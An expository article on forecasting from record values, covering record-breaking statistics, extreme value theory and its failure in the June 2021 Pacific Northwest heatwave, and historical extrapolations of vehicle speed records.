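# Forecasting from record values: when extrapolating the extreme case misleads and when it helps

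## Records, maxima and typical values

Forecasting from record values means tracking the best case seen so far at each date and extrapolating the trend. People have done this with the fastest vehicle, the oldest person, the richest person and the largest AI training run, partly because somebody always writes the record down, while the rest of the group often goes unmeasured. The statistical theory of records goes back to a 1952 paper by K. N. Chandler. It is most useful to forecasters as a baseline for how often and how far records rise when nothing about the group changes.

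A *record* is an observation larger than all earlier ones in its series (for race times, smaller), and the first observation counts as one. The *running maximum* is the best value so far at each date, so it can only stay level or improve. The *typical value* is the median or mean of the whole group from which the record holder comes.

January rain in Vancouver shows how far a record can exceed the typical value. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) lists 65 years of the city's monthly precipitation, covering 1900 to 1966 with two years missing. The January record almost tripled, from 7.24 inches in 1900 to 11.28 in 1901, 12.16 in 1925 and 20.65 in 1935. The median January had 8.9 inches in the first 33 years of the series and 8.1 inches in the remaining 32. The record rose because the series came to include more Januaries, one of them extreme, and not because Januaries got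 wetter.

### How often records fall

If observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and ties cannot happen, each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the largest. The nth draw therefore has a 1/n chance of being a record, meaning the largest so far. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

Adding these chances gives the expected number of records in n draws:

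1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For large n this sum is close to ln n + 0.577, which grows very slowly. The sum is 2.9 for ten draws, 5.2 for a hundred, 7.5 for a thousand and 14.4 for a million. Glick found that even mathematicians guess far too high. He came to the subject through timber testing, where the slow growth saves money. To find the weakest of 1,000 boards, a laboratory can load each board only up to the lowest breaking load so far. Only the boards that set a new low break, which is seven or eight boards on average.

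Weather data fit the rule well. For 65 years of data, the formula gives 4.76 records. Glick counted record highs and lows in the twelve monthly precipitation series, reading each forwards and backwards, and got an average of 4.77. Those 48 counts overlap heavily, so the closeness of the match is partly luck, but they show no sign of a trend.

Stewart (2026), in *Record Statistics of Non-Independent and Identically Distributed Random Variables*, counts 14 records in 80 runnings of the Sydney to Hobart yacht race. Chance alone would give about 5, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so an excess that large means something changed. F. G. Foster and A. Stuart turned the count of records into a formal test for trend in 1954. Sporting attempts are also not independent. Barrow (2004), in *Outer space*, points out that pole vaulters keep learning and refining their technique, so each attempt builds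 on earlier ones.

When the distribution does not change, the same symmetry determines how long records last. The largest of n + m draws is equally likely to be any of them, so a record set at time n survives m further draws with probability n/(n + m). Its chance of being broken by time 2n is therefore one half. Vancouver's January record of 1935 came in the 34th year of the series. Its chance of lasting through the 65th year was 34/65, or 52 per cent, and it did last.

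The mean wait is a stranger thing. It equals the sum of the survival chances over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

n × (1/n + 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + ...)

This sum grows without limit, so the mean wait for the next record is infinite, as Chandler proved, though the most likely wait is one draw. The median wait is finite but grows roughly 2.7-fold with each record. Glick's figures are 4 draws after the second record, 69 after the fifth and 1,316 after the eighth. Krug pointed out in *Records in a changing world* (2007) that, given the date of one record, the expected date of the previous record is about half as far along the series, while the expected date of the next is infinite. Any forecast that gives an average date for the next record therefore relies on an assumption that the group has changed in some way.

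### How far the maximum grows

The 1/n rule covers the timing of records. Their size depends on the distribution, and above all on its tail.

The derivation is simplest for the exponential distribution, which is memoryless, meaning that when a draw beats the old record, the margin follows the same exponential distribution as a fresh draw. With a mean of 1, each new record therefore adds 1 on average, so the expected maximum of n draws equals the expected number of records. This is the same sum as before, which is 5.2 for 100 draws and 9.8 for 10,000.

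A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are common enough for the largest to be far larger than the typical one. With a minimum of 1, the share of cases above x is x^(−α), where α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the expected maximum of n cases grows in proportion to n^(1/α). A normal distribution has a thinner tail, and its expected maximum grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n.

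| Distribution | Median | Expected maximum, 100 draws | Expected maximum, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations from the mean | 0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.69 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, α = 1.5 | 1.59 | 58 | 1,240 |

The median is the same for 100 draws as for 10,000 in every row. Someone who watches the best of a Pareto field go from 58 to 1,240 may have watched nothing except a hundredfold growth in entrants. The word "expected" also needs care in that row. Half of all batches of 100 have a largest value below about 28, because a few enormous values pull the mean up to 58. (With a tail this heavy, the largest case can also make up a visible share of the total.)

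Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, plotted the greatest recorded human height in several countries against population. Denmark, with 5.3 million people, had a record of 2.20 metres, and the United States, with 268 million, had 2.31 metres. A curve for the maximum of a normal distribution with a mean of 1.80 metres fits the points well, but they chose its standard deviation, 8 centimetres, so that about as many points lay above the curve as below. They list an American mean of 1.755 metres and a standard deviation of 7.1 centimetres, which put the American record holder 7.8 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution with those values would place nobody that tall in a country of that size. Good measurements of typical values are therefore not enough to determine the extremes, so endpoints and return levels need a separate theory.

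The method can work very well over a modest range. Gembris and colleagues treated the best time at each year's German championships as a draw from a normal distribution. The yearly best in the men's 100 metres averaged 10.35 seconds from 1973 to 1984, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If nothing changed, the best time of the next twelve years should be near 10.15. It was 10.16, and the yearly best again averaged 10.35. Only four of the 22 men's events ended clearly outside the forecast range. All four results were better than forecast, and the average had shifted in those events too.

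The same calculation did much worse on the yearly world bests. Its forecasts for the 1990s, based on the 1980s, missed by more than two standard errors in 11 of 19 events. Athletes did better than forecast in nine of those events and worse in two. I think the baseline should be used this way, to identify which results need explaining, since those that match the forecast can be accounted for without appealing to progress.

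### More attempts or better ones

Two simple kinds of change keep records coming at a steady rate instead of the dwindling 1/n. One is growth in the number of attempts. In 1975 Yang, trying to explain why Olympic records fall so often, supposed that attempts multiply by a factor L each period while the distribution stays put. Every attempt so far is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of a record in period n is that period's share of all attempts to date:

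L^n / (L + L^2 + ... + L^n)

As n grows, this tends to 1 − 1/L. If attempts double every period, about half of all periods bring a record. Krug reports that Yang estimated a growth factor of about 1.08 between successive Olympic Games. That gives a record at roughly one Games in 13 or 14, far below the actual frequency, and Yang concluded that growth alone could not explain how often records occurred. For records to occur at half of all Games, attempts would have to double every four years.

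The other kind of change is drift, a steady shift over time of the whole distribution, including typical values. In 1985 Ballerini and Resnick took independent draws from a single distribution and added c × n to the nth draw, where c is fixed and positive. They proved that the record rate tends to a positive constant if the distribution has a finite mean. For exponential draws with mean 1, Stewart finds that the second record arrives on average at draw 3.95 when the drift is 0.1 per draw, and at draw 2.64 when it is 0.5. Without drift, that average is infinite.

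A slow drift takes a long time to show up in the count of records. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the exact record rate for one convenient case, the Gumbel distribution with scale 1:

(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

With c = 0.01, the tenth draw is a record with probability 0.105, compared with 0.100 without drift. By the thousandth draw, the probabilities are 0.010 with drift and 0.001 without. The probability with drift approaches 1 − e^(−c) in the long run, which equals Yang's formula, 1 − 1/L, when c = ln L.

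The agreement extends well beyond the rate. The Gumbel distribution is the limiting shape for the maxima of many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential. With scale 1, the chance that a draw falls below x is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

In the first, people make N × L^n attempts in period n, all from the same F. The best attempt falls below x only if every attempt does, and the chance of that is

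F(x)^(N × L^n) = exp(−N × L^n × e^(−x))

In the second world the number of attempts stays at N, but the whole distribution moves up by ln L each period. A single attempt in period n falls below x with probability F(x − n ln L), so for the best of N the chance is

F(x − n ln L)^N = exp(−N × e^(−x + n ln L)) = exp(−N × L^n × e^(−x))

The two expressions are identical. Since the periods are independent, the whole series of maxima has the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the records, the running maximum and the waits. But the median attempt stays at 0.37 in the first world, while in the second it rises by ln L every period, or 0.69 if L is 2. No test on the maxima alone can separate "more people tried" from "the typical case improved", however long the series. Adding the runners-up hardly helps, because when N is large, the number of attempts above any high mark is also nearly the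 same in both worlds. Telling them apart requires knowing the number of attempts or the typical value. Yang was able to reach a conclusion by using an estimate of growth in attempts.

The identity is exact only for the Gumbel shape, but similar relations hold for other shapes. In a heavy Pareto-like tail, multiplying the attempts by L has nearly the same effect on the maximum as multiplying every value by L^(1/α). In a normal distribution, each further doubling of attempts adds a little less than the last, so a maximum that climbs steadily for a very long time is evidence of drift, unless the growth in attempts has been speeding up. Real groups usually make more attempts and improve at the same time. *Embedding sequences of successive maxima in extremal processes, with applications* (Ballerini and Resnick, 1987) covers growth, linear improvement and the combination in one framework.

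### Luck at the top

Forecasters often use a record to estimate an underlying quantity, such as an athlete's ability. But the measured value also reflects luck or measurement error, so picking the largest value tends to pick a case with good luck, an effect called the selection bias of the maximum.

If 100 contestants have true abilities that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and independent luck of the same size is added to each score, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 and the top score averages 3.55 above the mean. For normal distributions, the expected true ability behind a score is the mean plus a fixed fraction of the score's distance from it. That fraction is the variance of ability divided by the total variance, here one half. The winner's true ability therefore averages 1.77 above the mean, and the other half of the lead is luck. The best true ability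 in the field averages 2.5 above the mean, so the winner is often not the ablest contestant. The bias grows with the number of contestants. With 10,000, the top score averages 5.4 above the mean, and the part that comes from luck rises from 1.77 to 2.7.

If the winner competes again with fresh luck, the expected score is 1.77, compared with the winning score of 3.55. This drop is regression to the mean, and it happens even if the winner is as good as before. It doesn't show on a chart of the running maximum, because the line stays at the lucky value until somebody beats it. A measurement error that sets a false record also stays on the chart until it is beaten, while an error that makes a score too low usually doesn't affect the line.

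Gembris and colleagues found that the same athlete hardly ever had the best mark two years in a row, with exceptions such as the discus thrower Lars Riedel. They took this as support for treating the years as independent. The same turnover would also occur if the top athletes were close in ability and luck on the day decided between them, though injuries and retirements would cause some of it too.

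A record is a real observation, such as a race time or a rainfall total. It biases a forecast when the forecaster treats it as the holder's normal level or as the starting point for the next record.

### Fitting a line to records

A straight line fitted by least squares in 1935 to Vancouver's four January records would have risen 0.28 inches a year and reached 26.9 inches in 1966. The wettest of the 31 Januaries after 1935 had 14.08 inches, and the median stayed near 8.

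A line fitted through records always slopes upwards because each record exceeds the one before it, so the slope alone is no evidence that the group has changed. The line also rests on very few points, since a series of 1,000 observations with no trend produces only about seven or eight records. Plotting the running maximum for every year turns Vancouver's four points into 65, but these are the same four values repeated. Either way, the fit ignores what happened in the years when the record stood, including how close each year came to breaking it.

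The points are also not independent. Each record value builds on the last, and when there is drift, the timing of records can be linked too. Wergen (2012) reviews the results in *Records in stochastic processes*. With tails lighter than the exponential, a record tends to make another one at the next step less likely than usual, and with heavier tails, more likely. Ordinary regression errors assume independent scatter around the line, so they have little meaning here.

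A more careful model does not remove the problem if it is fitted only to records. In 1985, Tryfos and Blackmore published forecasts for several running events based only on record-breaking performances. The events had clear trends, and Gembris and colleagues report that the forecasts fell well short of the actual improvement. Extrapolating from records can therefore understate a real trend as well as suggest one that does not exist, as the Vancouver line does.

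Statisticians now use more than the records alone when they can get the data. *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* (Mabe and Smith, 2026) uses the best 20 times from the Chicago women's marathon in each year from 1998 to 2024, except 2020, when there was no race. These 520 times are enough to show a clear downward trend and strongly suggest a break in the mid-2010s, around when a new kind of running shoe arrived. But they all come from the front of the field, and the best times can fall either because runners get faster or because more people enter. Separating the two effects would still require the number of entrants or the times of ordinary finishers.

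## Extreme value theory and what it assumes

Statisticians who use more data than just the records usually turn to extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a dataset and can be used to estimate values beyond any yet seen. Engineers use it to choose the height of sea walls. Others have applied it to the fastest possible running times, limits to lifespan and rare outputs of language models. The theory rests on two limit theorems, and every application to real data adds its own assumptions. Such assumptions failed badly in the June 2021 heat wave in western North America.

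### The distribution of maxima

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take independent draws from one distribution, divide them into blocks of equal length and keep the largest value in each block. Longer blocks have larger maxima, so shift and rescale the maxima to keep them comparable. If their distribution then settles on a limit as the blocks grow, and the limit is not a single point, it must belong to one family, whatever distribution the draws came from. This is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, in which the chance that a block maximum is at most x is

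F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ marks roughly where the maxima lie (about 37 per cent of them fall below it), and the scale σ measures their spread. The shape ξ determines the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), which is the Gumbel distribution again.

A shape below zero means that the tail has an endpoint, a value that no draw can exceed. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, gives temperature and sea level as typical cases. A shape of zero means an exponential tail, which thins out fast but has no endpoint. The longest gap of the day between calls to a switchboard behaves this way if calls arrive at random at a steady rate. A shape above zero means a heavy tail, which extreme rainfall usually has. For heavy tails, the shape ξ equals 1/α, where α is the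 tail index, so the Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 has a shape of 0.67.

The family has a property that makes extrapolation possible. The maximum of m draws from a GEV distribution also follows a GEV distribution, with the same shape and a new location:

μ + σ(m^ξ − 1)/ξ

Going from the hottest day of a year to the hottest day of a century means setting m to 100. The location then rises by 2.7 scale units if ξ is −0.25, by 4.6 if ξ is zero and by 8.6 if ξ is 0.25. Any extrapolation beyond the data therefore depends on the shape parameter ξ, which is also the hardest of the three parameters to estimate.

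The theorem describes infinitely long blocks, so it only approximates the behavior of real, finite ones. In *How long should a block be?*, Belzile and Davison (2026) analyzed 921 daily peak wind gusts from a Californian weather station, the highest of which was 92 miles per hour. When they treated each day as a block, the fitted distribution put the strongest gust in 50 years far above 92. Blocks of several days gave lower estimates that roughly agreed with each other. Blocks that are too long leave few maxima to fit.

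### Values above a threshold

The second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, drops the blocks. Choose a high threshold u and look only at the observations above it, measuring how far each one exceeds it. Under mild conditions, as the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an excess larger than x is

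(1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−x/σ_u) when ξ is zero. The shape ξ is the same as for the block maxima, and the scale σ_u depends on the threshold. If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of σ_u + ξ(v − u). Analysts use this as a check, by raising the threshold and seeing whether the fitted shape stays put.

The peaks-over-threshold method fits this distribution to all the excesses. Choosing the threshold is a compromise, because a high one leaves few observations and a low one includes ordinary values that have no bearing on the tail. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for making this choice.

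Extreme value methods improve on records mostly by using more observations. A stable series of 65 years has about five records but 65 annual maxima, and if the daily values are available, it may have several hundred observations above a sensible threshold. A year's second-worst storm can be worse than the worst storm in most years, but records and annual maxima both leave it out. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) compares fits to the highest value in each block with fits to the ten highest for sea levels at Lowestoft on the English coast. Using the ten highest narrowed the confidence interval for the 250-year level by more than two-thirds.

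Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, found that neither method is always better, because their relative performance depends on how quickly the distribution approaches each method's limit. Where the two methods converge at the same rate, block maxima usually give estimates with less variance and more bias. Clustered extremes are also easier to handle with block maxima. When ξ is below −0.5, the tail has a very sharp endpoint, and the largest observation alone locates it unusually well.

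### From data to a return level and an endpoint

Suppose a town has a long series of daily temperatures and wants to know how hot a very rare day could be.

1. Take the hottest day of each year.
2. Find the μ, σ and ξ that make the observed maxima most probable (maximum likelihood), and check the fitted distribution against the data.
3. Choose a period of T years. The T-year return level is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T, so set F(x) to 1 − 1/T and solve for x:

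   μ + (σ/ξ) × ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

4. If ξ is below zero, let T grow without limit. The return level then approaches the endpoint, μ − σ/ξ.

If an average of λ values a year exceed the threshold u, the T-year return level is u + (σ_u/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1), and the endpoint is u − σ_u/ξ.

In a stable climate, a 100-year level has a 63 per cent chance of being exceeded at least once in a given century, and exceedances in two consecutive years are quite possible.

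The endpoint is 4 scale units above the location when the shape is −0.25 and 10 units above when the shape is −0.10. Only the shape varies in the table; the location stays at 30 °C and the scale at 2 °C.

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 33.4 °C | 35.5 °C | 36.6 °C | 38 °C |
| −0.10 | 34.0 °C | 37.4 °C | 40.0 °C | 50 °C |
| 0 | 34.5 °C | 39.2 °C | 43.8 °C | none |

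The 10-year levels differ by about one degree, so a few decades of data are hardly enough to distinguish the rows. Depending on which rows are compared, the endpoints differ by 12 degrees or one row has no endpoint.

This is why confidence intervals for endpoints are so wide. For n exceedances, the standard error of the fitted shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n in large samples. With 100 exceedances and a fitted shape of −0.25, the standard error is 0.075, so a 95 per cent interval for the shape runs from about −0.40 to −0.10. If we hold the scale fixed for simplicity, the estimated endpoint is 4 scale units above the threshold, with an asymmetric interval from 2.5 to 10. With only 25 exceedances, the interval for the shape includes zero, so the interval for the endpoint has no upper limit.

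The lopsidedness comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The data also restrict the lower side, because the endpoint cannot lie below an observed value. The lifespan data in *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) show the same asymmetry, and a symmetric interval there would be very misleading.

A fit to a finite sample can also imply an endpoint where none exists. A normal distribution has no upper limit, and the limiting shape for its extremes is zero. But its extremes approach that limit so slowly that fits to normal data give a negative shape in practice, as Belzile and Davison point out. At a threshold that only 1 per cent of values exceed, the best-matching shape is about −0.13, which implies an endpoint 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. A larger sample and a higher threshold would move that endpoint up.

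People still use endpoints for planning. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of continental France, treats the fitted endpoint as the maximum possible temperature. It uses the difference between that endpoint and the median annual maximum as the range of heat that equipment might face. The paper gives an uncertainty range for each estimate, which a planner would need at least as much as the estimate.

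### Assumptions, and what a trend can add

The first assumption is that a single stable process produces all the maxima and the future values being forecast, so they all come from the same distribution.

The second assumption is that there is enough independent data. Five hot days in a row give five exceedances but only about one event, so analysts traditionally kept just the peak of each cluster. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) instead models the dependence between consecutive days, because a heatwave's duration affects how much harm it does. Both theorems can still be used when dependence is short-lived, but the data then contain less information than the number of observations suggests.

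The third assumption is that no new mechanism takes over beyond the range of the data. A fifty-year record of floods caused by rain contains no information about the flood that would follow a dam failure upstream. A good fit to past floods can't test this assumption, which concerns values nobody has observed.

Climate researchers know that the first assumption is false for temperature, so they let the parameters change with a covariate, an outside variable measured over the same years. The simplest version of such a non-stationary model is

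μ(t) = μ0 + μ1 × G(t)

where G(t) is the global mean temperature in year t, and the scale and shape stay fixed. The whole distribution then drifts with G, and so do its return levels and its endpoint.

Letting the location μ(t) vary with a covariate corrects the average level of the maxima but little else. The gap between the location and the endpoint is still −σ/ξ, so an error in the shape ξ carries over to the estimated endpoint. Ordinary years determine the trend, and the most extreme years may not follow it. Each further covariate adds parameters to estimate from the same few decades of data. A forecast also needs future values of the covariate, which must themselves be forecast. Outside weather, μ(t) may also rise because there are more attempts, not because the attempts are better.

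### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, temperatures in the US Pacific Northwest and western Canada broke records by several degrees. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record, and a wildfire spread there the next day. British Columbia alone had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, set out to estimate how rare the heat wave was and how much climate change had contributed. They averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the highest value of each year from 1950. They then fitted a GEV distribution to these annual maxima, letting its location shift with global mean temperature and keeping its scale and shape constant.

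The model fitted the data through 2020 very well. The location parameter had risen about twice as fast as global temperature, as expected over a continent in summer. The shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the upper endpoint for 2021 at 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The highest value through 2020 was 34.0 °C.

The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, which exceeded the endpoint by 4.2 °C, more than three times the stated uncertainty. The model had therefore given this temperature a probability of zero. Nothing in the fit to the earlier years had indicated this problem.

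Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. In the first, they still left out the 2021 value but rejected every version of the model whose endpoint lay below it. The shape moved to about −0.2, the fit to the earlier years became noticeably worse, and the return period was at least 10,000 years. In the second, they included the 2021 value. The return period was then about 1,000 years, with a 95 per cent interval starting at 100 years, and the shape could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.

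They found none of the three fits fully satisfactory and used 1,000 years as a working figure. The estimate therefore ranges from impossible to once in 1,000 years, depending on how the analyst treats a single observation. Leaving the event out avoids a selection bias, since nobody would have studied this region in this way without the heatwave, but it discards the most informative value in the series. For the Portland airport station, the third method gave a return period of 700 years, with a lower bound of 70.

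Their conclusion about climate change was firmer than their estimate of the return period. Combining observations with climate models, they estimated that the heatwave was about 2 °C hotter than an equally rare one would have been in the late nineteenth century, and that an event this hot had become at least 150 times more likely. They called the heatwave virtually impossible without human-caused warming, and argued that this conclusion did not depend strongly on the exact return period.

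### Bad luck or a different kind of event

Philip and colleagues suggested that the jump may have been a very unlikely draw from the same distribution as before, or that feedbacks may have amplified the heat, so that the event belonged to a different population from earlier heatwaves. In support of the first explanation, they noted that the affected area covers about 1.5 per cent of the world's land, so there could be some 60 such areas. A 1,000-year event should then occur in one of them about every 15 years, and people study the places where it occurs. But this calculation relies on the 1,000-year estimate, which came from a fit that already assumed a single population.

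*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) reviews several other results that make bad luck alone a less plausible explanation. In one large set of climate simulations, similarly extreme departures had return periods of about 100,000 years. Tree rings suggest that the summer was the region's hottest in the past millennium. Another team found that adding 2021 to the data made the GEV distribution fit poorly at many stations, although any outlier large enough to prompt a study would worsen the fit somewhat.

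In June 2021, a ridge of high pressure stalled over the region, and the air beneath it sank and warmed by compression. Several days earlier, water condensing into clouds and rain over the Pacific had already heated that air. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) adds near-maximum midsummer sunshine under clear skies, and winds from the land that kept cool sea air away. Past heatwaves in the region had similar ingredients, but in 2021 several of them were unusually strong at once, including record temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere.

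This falls between the two readings. Familiar mechanisms, rather than a wholly new one, combined at strengths not represented in the seventy annual maxima, and the fitted shape greatly understated the uncertainty about temperatures above those maxima. Weather services, whose models simulate the physics, accurately predicted the temperatures several days ahead.

### Methods that respond to the failure

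One response is to use data from nearby stations. If a station missed the worst heatwaves by chance, its estimated tail will be misleadingly short, but nearby stations may have recorded those heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues fitted four models to data up to 2020 from 438 stations in the region, then counted how many stations exceeded their estimated endpoint in 2021. With only a greenhouse-gas trend, 38 per cent did. Adding covariates for drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28 per cent. Requiring nearby stations to have similar distributions reduced it to 10.3 per cent, and allowing for single heatwaves that hit many stations at once reduced it to 3.4 per cent. Without the urban covariate, the last figure was 9.4 per cent.

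Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, tested estimated upper bounds on temperature at stations worldwide. They withheld about 1,540 exceptionally hot annual maxima from 7,992 stations and counted how often the estimated bound was very likely above the withheld value. This happened in 16.2 per cent of cases with the simple trend model. Adding more covariates lowered the figure to 11.8 per cent, because single stations have too few years of data to support the extra parameters. The full spatial model reached 85.7 per cent.

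Coverage alone proves little, because a model can cover every event by setting its endpoint implausibly high, though the full model also gave the withheld values the highest probability overall. Removing the hottest years from a station's record lowers the endpoint fitted to the rest, so the test probably makes the simple method look worse than it would have to a forecaster with the complete record. Both studies also tested their methods on heatwaves that had already happened.

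Another response is to take the endpoint from physics. Nicolas and Hotz (2025), in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures*, start from the fact that air near the ground can warm only until it is light enough to rise and carry its heat away. For dry air this gives

surface limit = T500 + 9.8 °C × (height difference in kilometres)

where T500 is the temperature at the level where pressure is 500 hectopascals, and the height difference is measured from the ground to that level. With −8 °C at 5.8 kilometres, the limit at sea level is about 49 °C. They showed that an influential 2023 version of the bound was too high because of an inconsistency in its derivation. But real temperatures sometimes exceed their corrected bound as well, by about 4 degrees near Elko, Nevada, in July 2014, where the air just above very dry ground was much hotter than the theory allows for.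 The limit also rises and falls with the temperature aloft, which was itself at a record in June 2021.

Statisticians can build such a bound into the GEV distribution. Noyelle and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models*, simulated mid-latitude climates and found physical limits 3 to 8 °C higher than the endpoints from ordinary fits. They proposed a way to combine the two. If the endpoint is known, only two parameters remain to estimate. *Orthogonal parametrisations of Extreme-Value distributions* (2026) works out the mathematics of this case. Leterrier (2025), in *Extreme temperatures*, reported from work in progress that no observation exceeded the physics-based limit and that the fit stayed reasonable. Krakauer avoids a hard limit by blending the bounded distribution into one without an endpoint, so that no temperature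 gets a probability of exactly zero.

The newest methods replace much of the extrapolation with simulation. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses machine-learning emulators of climate models, which need so little computing power that they can simulate enormous numbers of years, enough for very rare heat and rain to occur often enough to count. *Extremes on Rewind* generates 1,000 simulations of the 2021 heatwave that start from a final condition. Such simulations can help explain how an extreme arose, but estimating its return period also requires knowing how often the atmosphere reaches that state. Counting events in a huge ensemble gives that frequency, provided the emulator is accurate for weather more extreme than any in its training data.

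## Vehicle speed records and other engineering records

Extreme value theory assumes that no new mechanism takes over beyond the range of the data. In engineering, a new mechanism often does take over. Aircraft took the speed record from trains, and rockets took it from aircraft. In the 1950s and 1960s, some forecasters thought this succession was regular enough to extrapolate, and they drew a single curve over the top speeds of all vehicles.

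### Near-infinite speed by 1982

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, drew the boldest of these curves in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He plotted a horse at 30 miles an hour, an 1830 locomotive at 10 and a 1905 one at 128, then aircraft at 30 miles an hour in 1903, 500 in the late 1930s, Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. The speed of each kind of vehicle rose and then levelled off, but the next kind reached higher speeds, so the combined curve kept steepening, even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

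Extending the speed curve implied that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. Stine worried that this might be too cautious, though he admitted that he had no idea how it would happen. His energy curve implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the whole Sun generates, roughly 20 trillion times the power that all of humanity uses today. He expected all such curves to go vertical before 2000, including one for life expectancy that implied immortality.

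The simplest curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date T is a hyperbola:

speed = C / (T − t)

where t is the year and C is a constant. Whenever the time left until T halves, the speed doubles. With T at 1982, speed would double between 1961 and mid-1971, again by late 1976 and again by mid-1979, with endless further doublings still to fit in. Exponential growth doubles at fixed intervals and never reaches infinity.

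Stine also reported that such a curve had once worked. In 1953, he wrote, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve to persuade people that space flight was coming. The curve reached orbital velocity in late 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. Sputnik went up in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959. The only evidence given for the 1953 forecast is Stine's own account, which he wrote after the event while working closely with a former chief of that office.

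A forecast of this kind is easy to reproduce, but its dates are sensitive to the data points used. A hyperbola through Stine's dates for Mach 1 and Mach 2 passes orbital velocity, about Mach 25, in 1956 and reaches infinity in 1957. But Scott Crossfield first flew at Mach 2 in 1953, a year later than Stine's date, and correcting this moves both forecast dates about two years later. The officers may have used other points. If they counted uncrewed rockets, the date would change again, because the German V-2 had already passed Mach 4 in the 1940s.

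There was some reason to trust steep curves in 1961, because cautious forecasts had just failed. The introduction to Stine's article lists several. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of the Fels Planetarium expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. At the start of 1958, experts polled by *Look* magazine expected the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine himself had said 1967. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. When *Look* asked again in January 1960, the experts correctly predicted people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. By then they could see which rockets were under development, which probably helped them more than a curve would have.

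Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, called the trend curves bogus because they join four or five quite different histories. That seems to me a fair criticism of the 1982 date, since the history of horses and locomotives doesn't determine when somebody will build a faster rocket. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, thought Stine might prove more right than wrong in outline, and recommended the article especially to people who like to attach dates to their predictions.

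### Envelope curves

Robert Ayres, a physicist who became an economist of technology, defended a more systematic version of the idea in works of 1968 and 1969. His version uses an *envelope curve*, a trend drawn over the best performance of successive technologies. Hetman describes the procedure in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 handbook for NATO's aerospace advisory group. The forecaster plots the S-shaped life cycle of each technology that does the same job, such as piston engines, jets and rockets, then draws the envelope along the upper edge of the S-curves and extends it instead of the latest S-curve. The forecast keeps rising when the current technology levels off, because it assumes that a successor will take over, even if nobody has invented one yet.

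There is good evidence that successors spread in a regular way. Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, found that steamships' share of American merchant tonnage stayed close to a logistic S-curve, passing 1 per cent in 1819 and 90 per cent by the 1920s. He also found that old technologies mostly stop growing because new ones arrive, and only rarely because of physical limits. But he studied only replacements that took place, so his cases cannot show that a successor will arrive next time. They also concern market share, and a new technology can take over a market without raising the top speed.

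Hetman's examples show how far people extended the method. One chart extends the speed envelope from express trains through aircraft and chemical rockets to interstellar spacecraft, with a time axis ending in 2000. Another fits an S-curve to the speeds of American combat aircraft, with a ceiling at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles an hour. Hetman expected envelopes to level off eventually. He also complained that writers on the subject had been using the same examples for a decade.

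Ayres himself moved away from smooth curves. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. Research yields large gains after a breakthrough, then smaller and smaller ones until the next barrier, and the timing of the next breakthrough is very hard to predict. An envelope curve drawn afterwards can hide the delay at each barrier, but a forecaster at a barrier needs to know how long the delay will last. Later, in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, Ayres questioned economists' assumption that every barrier will eventually be overcome.

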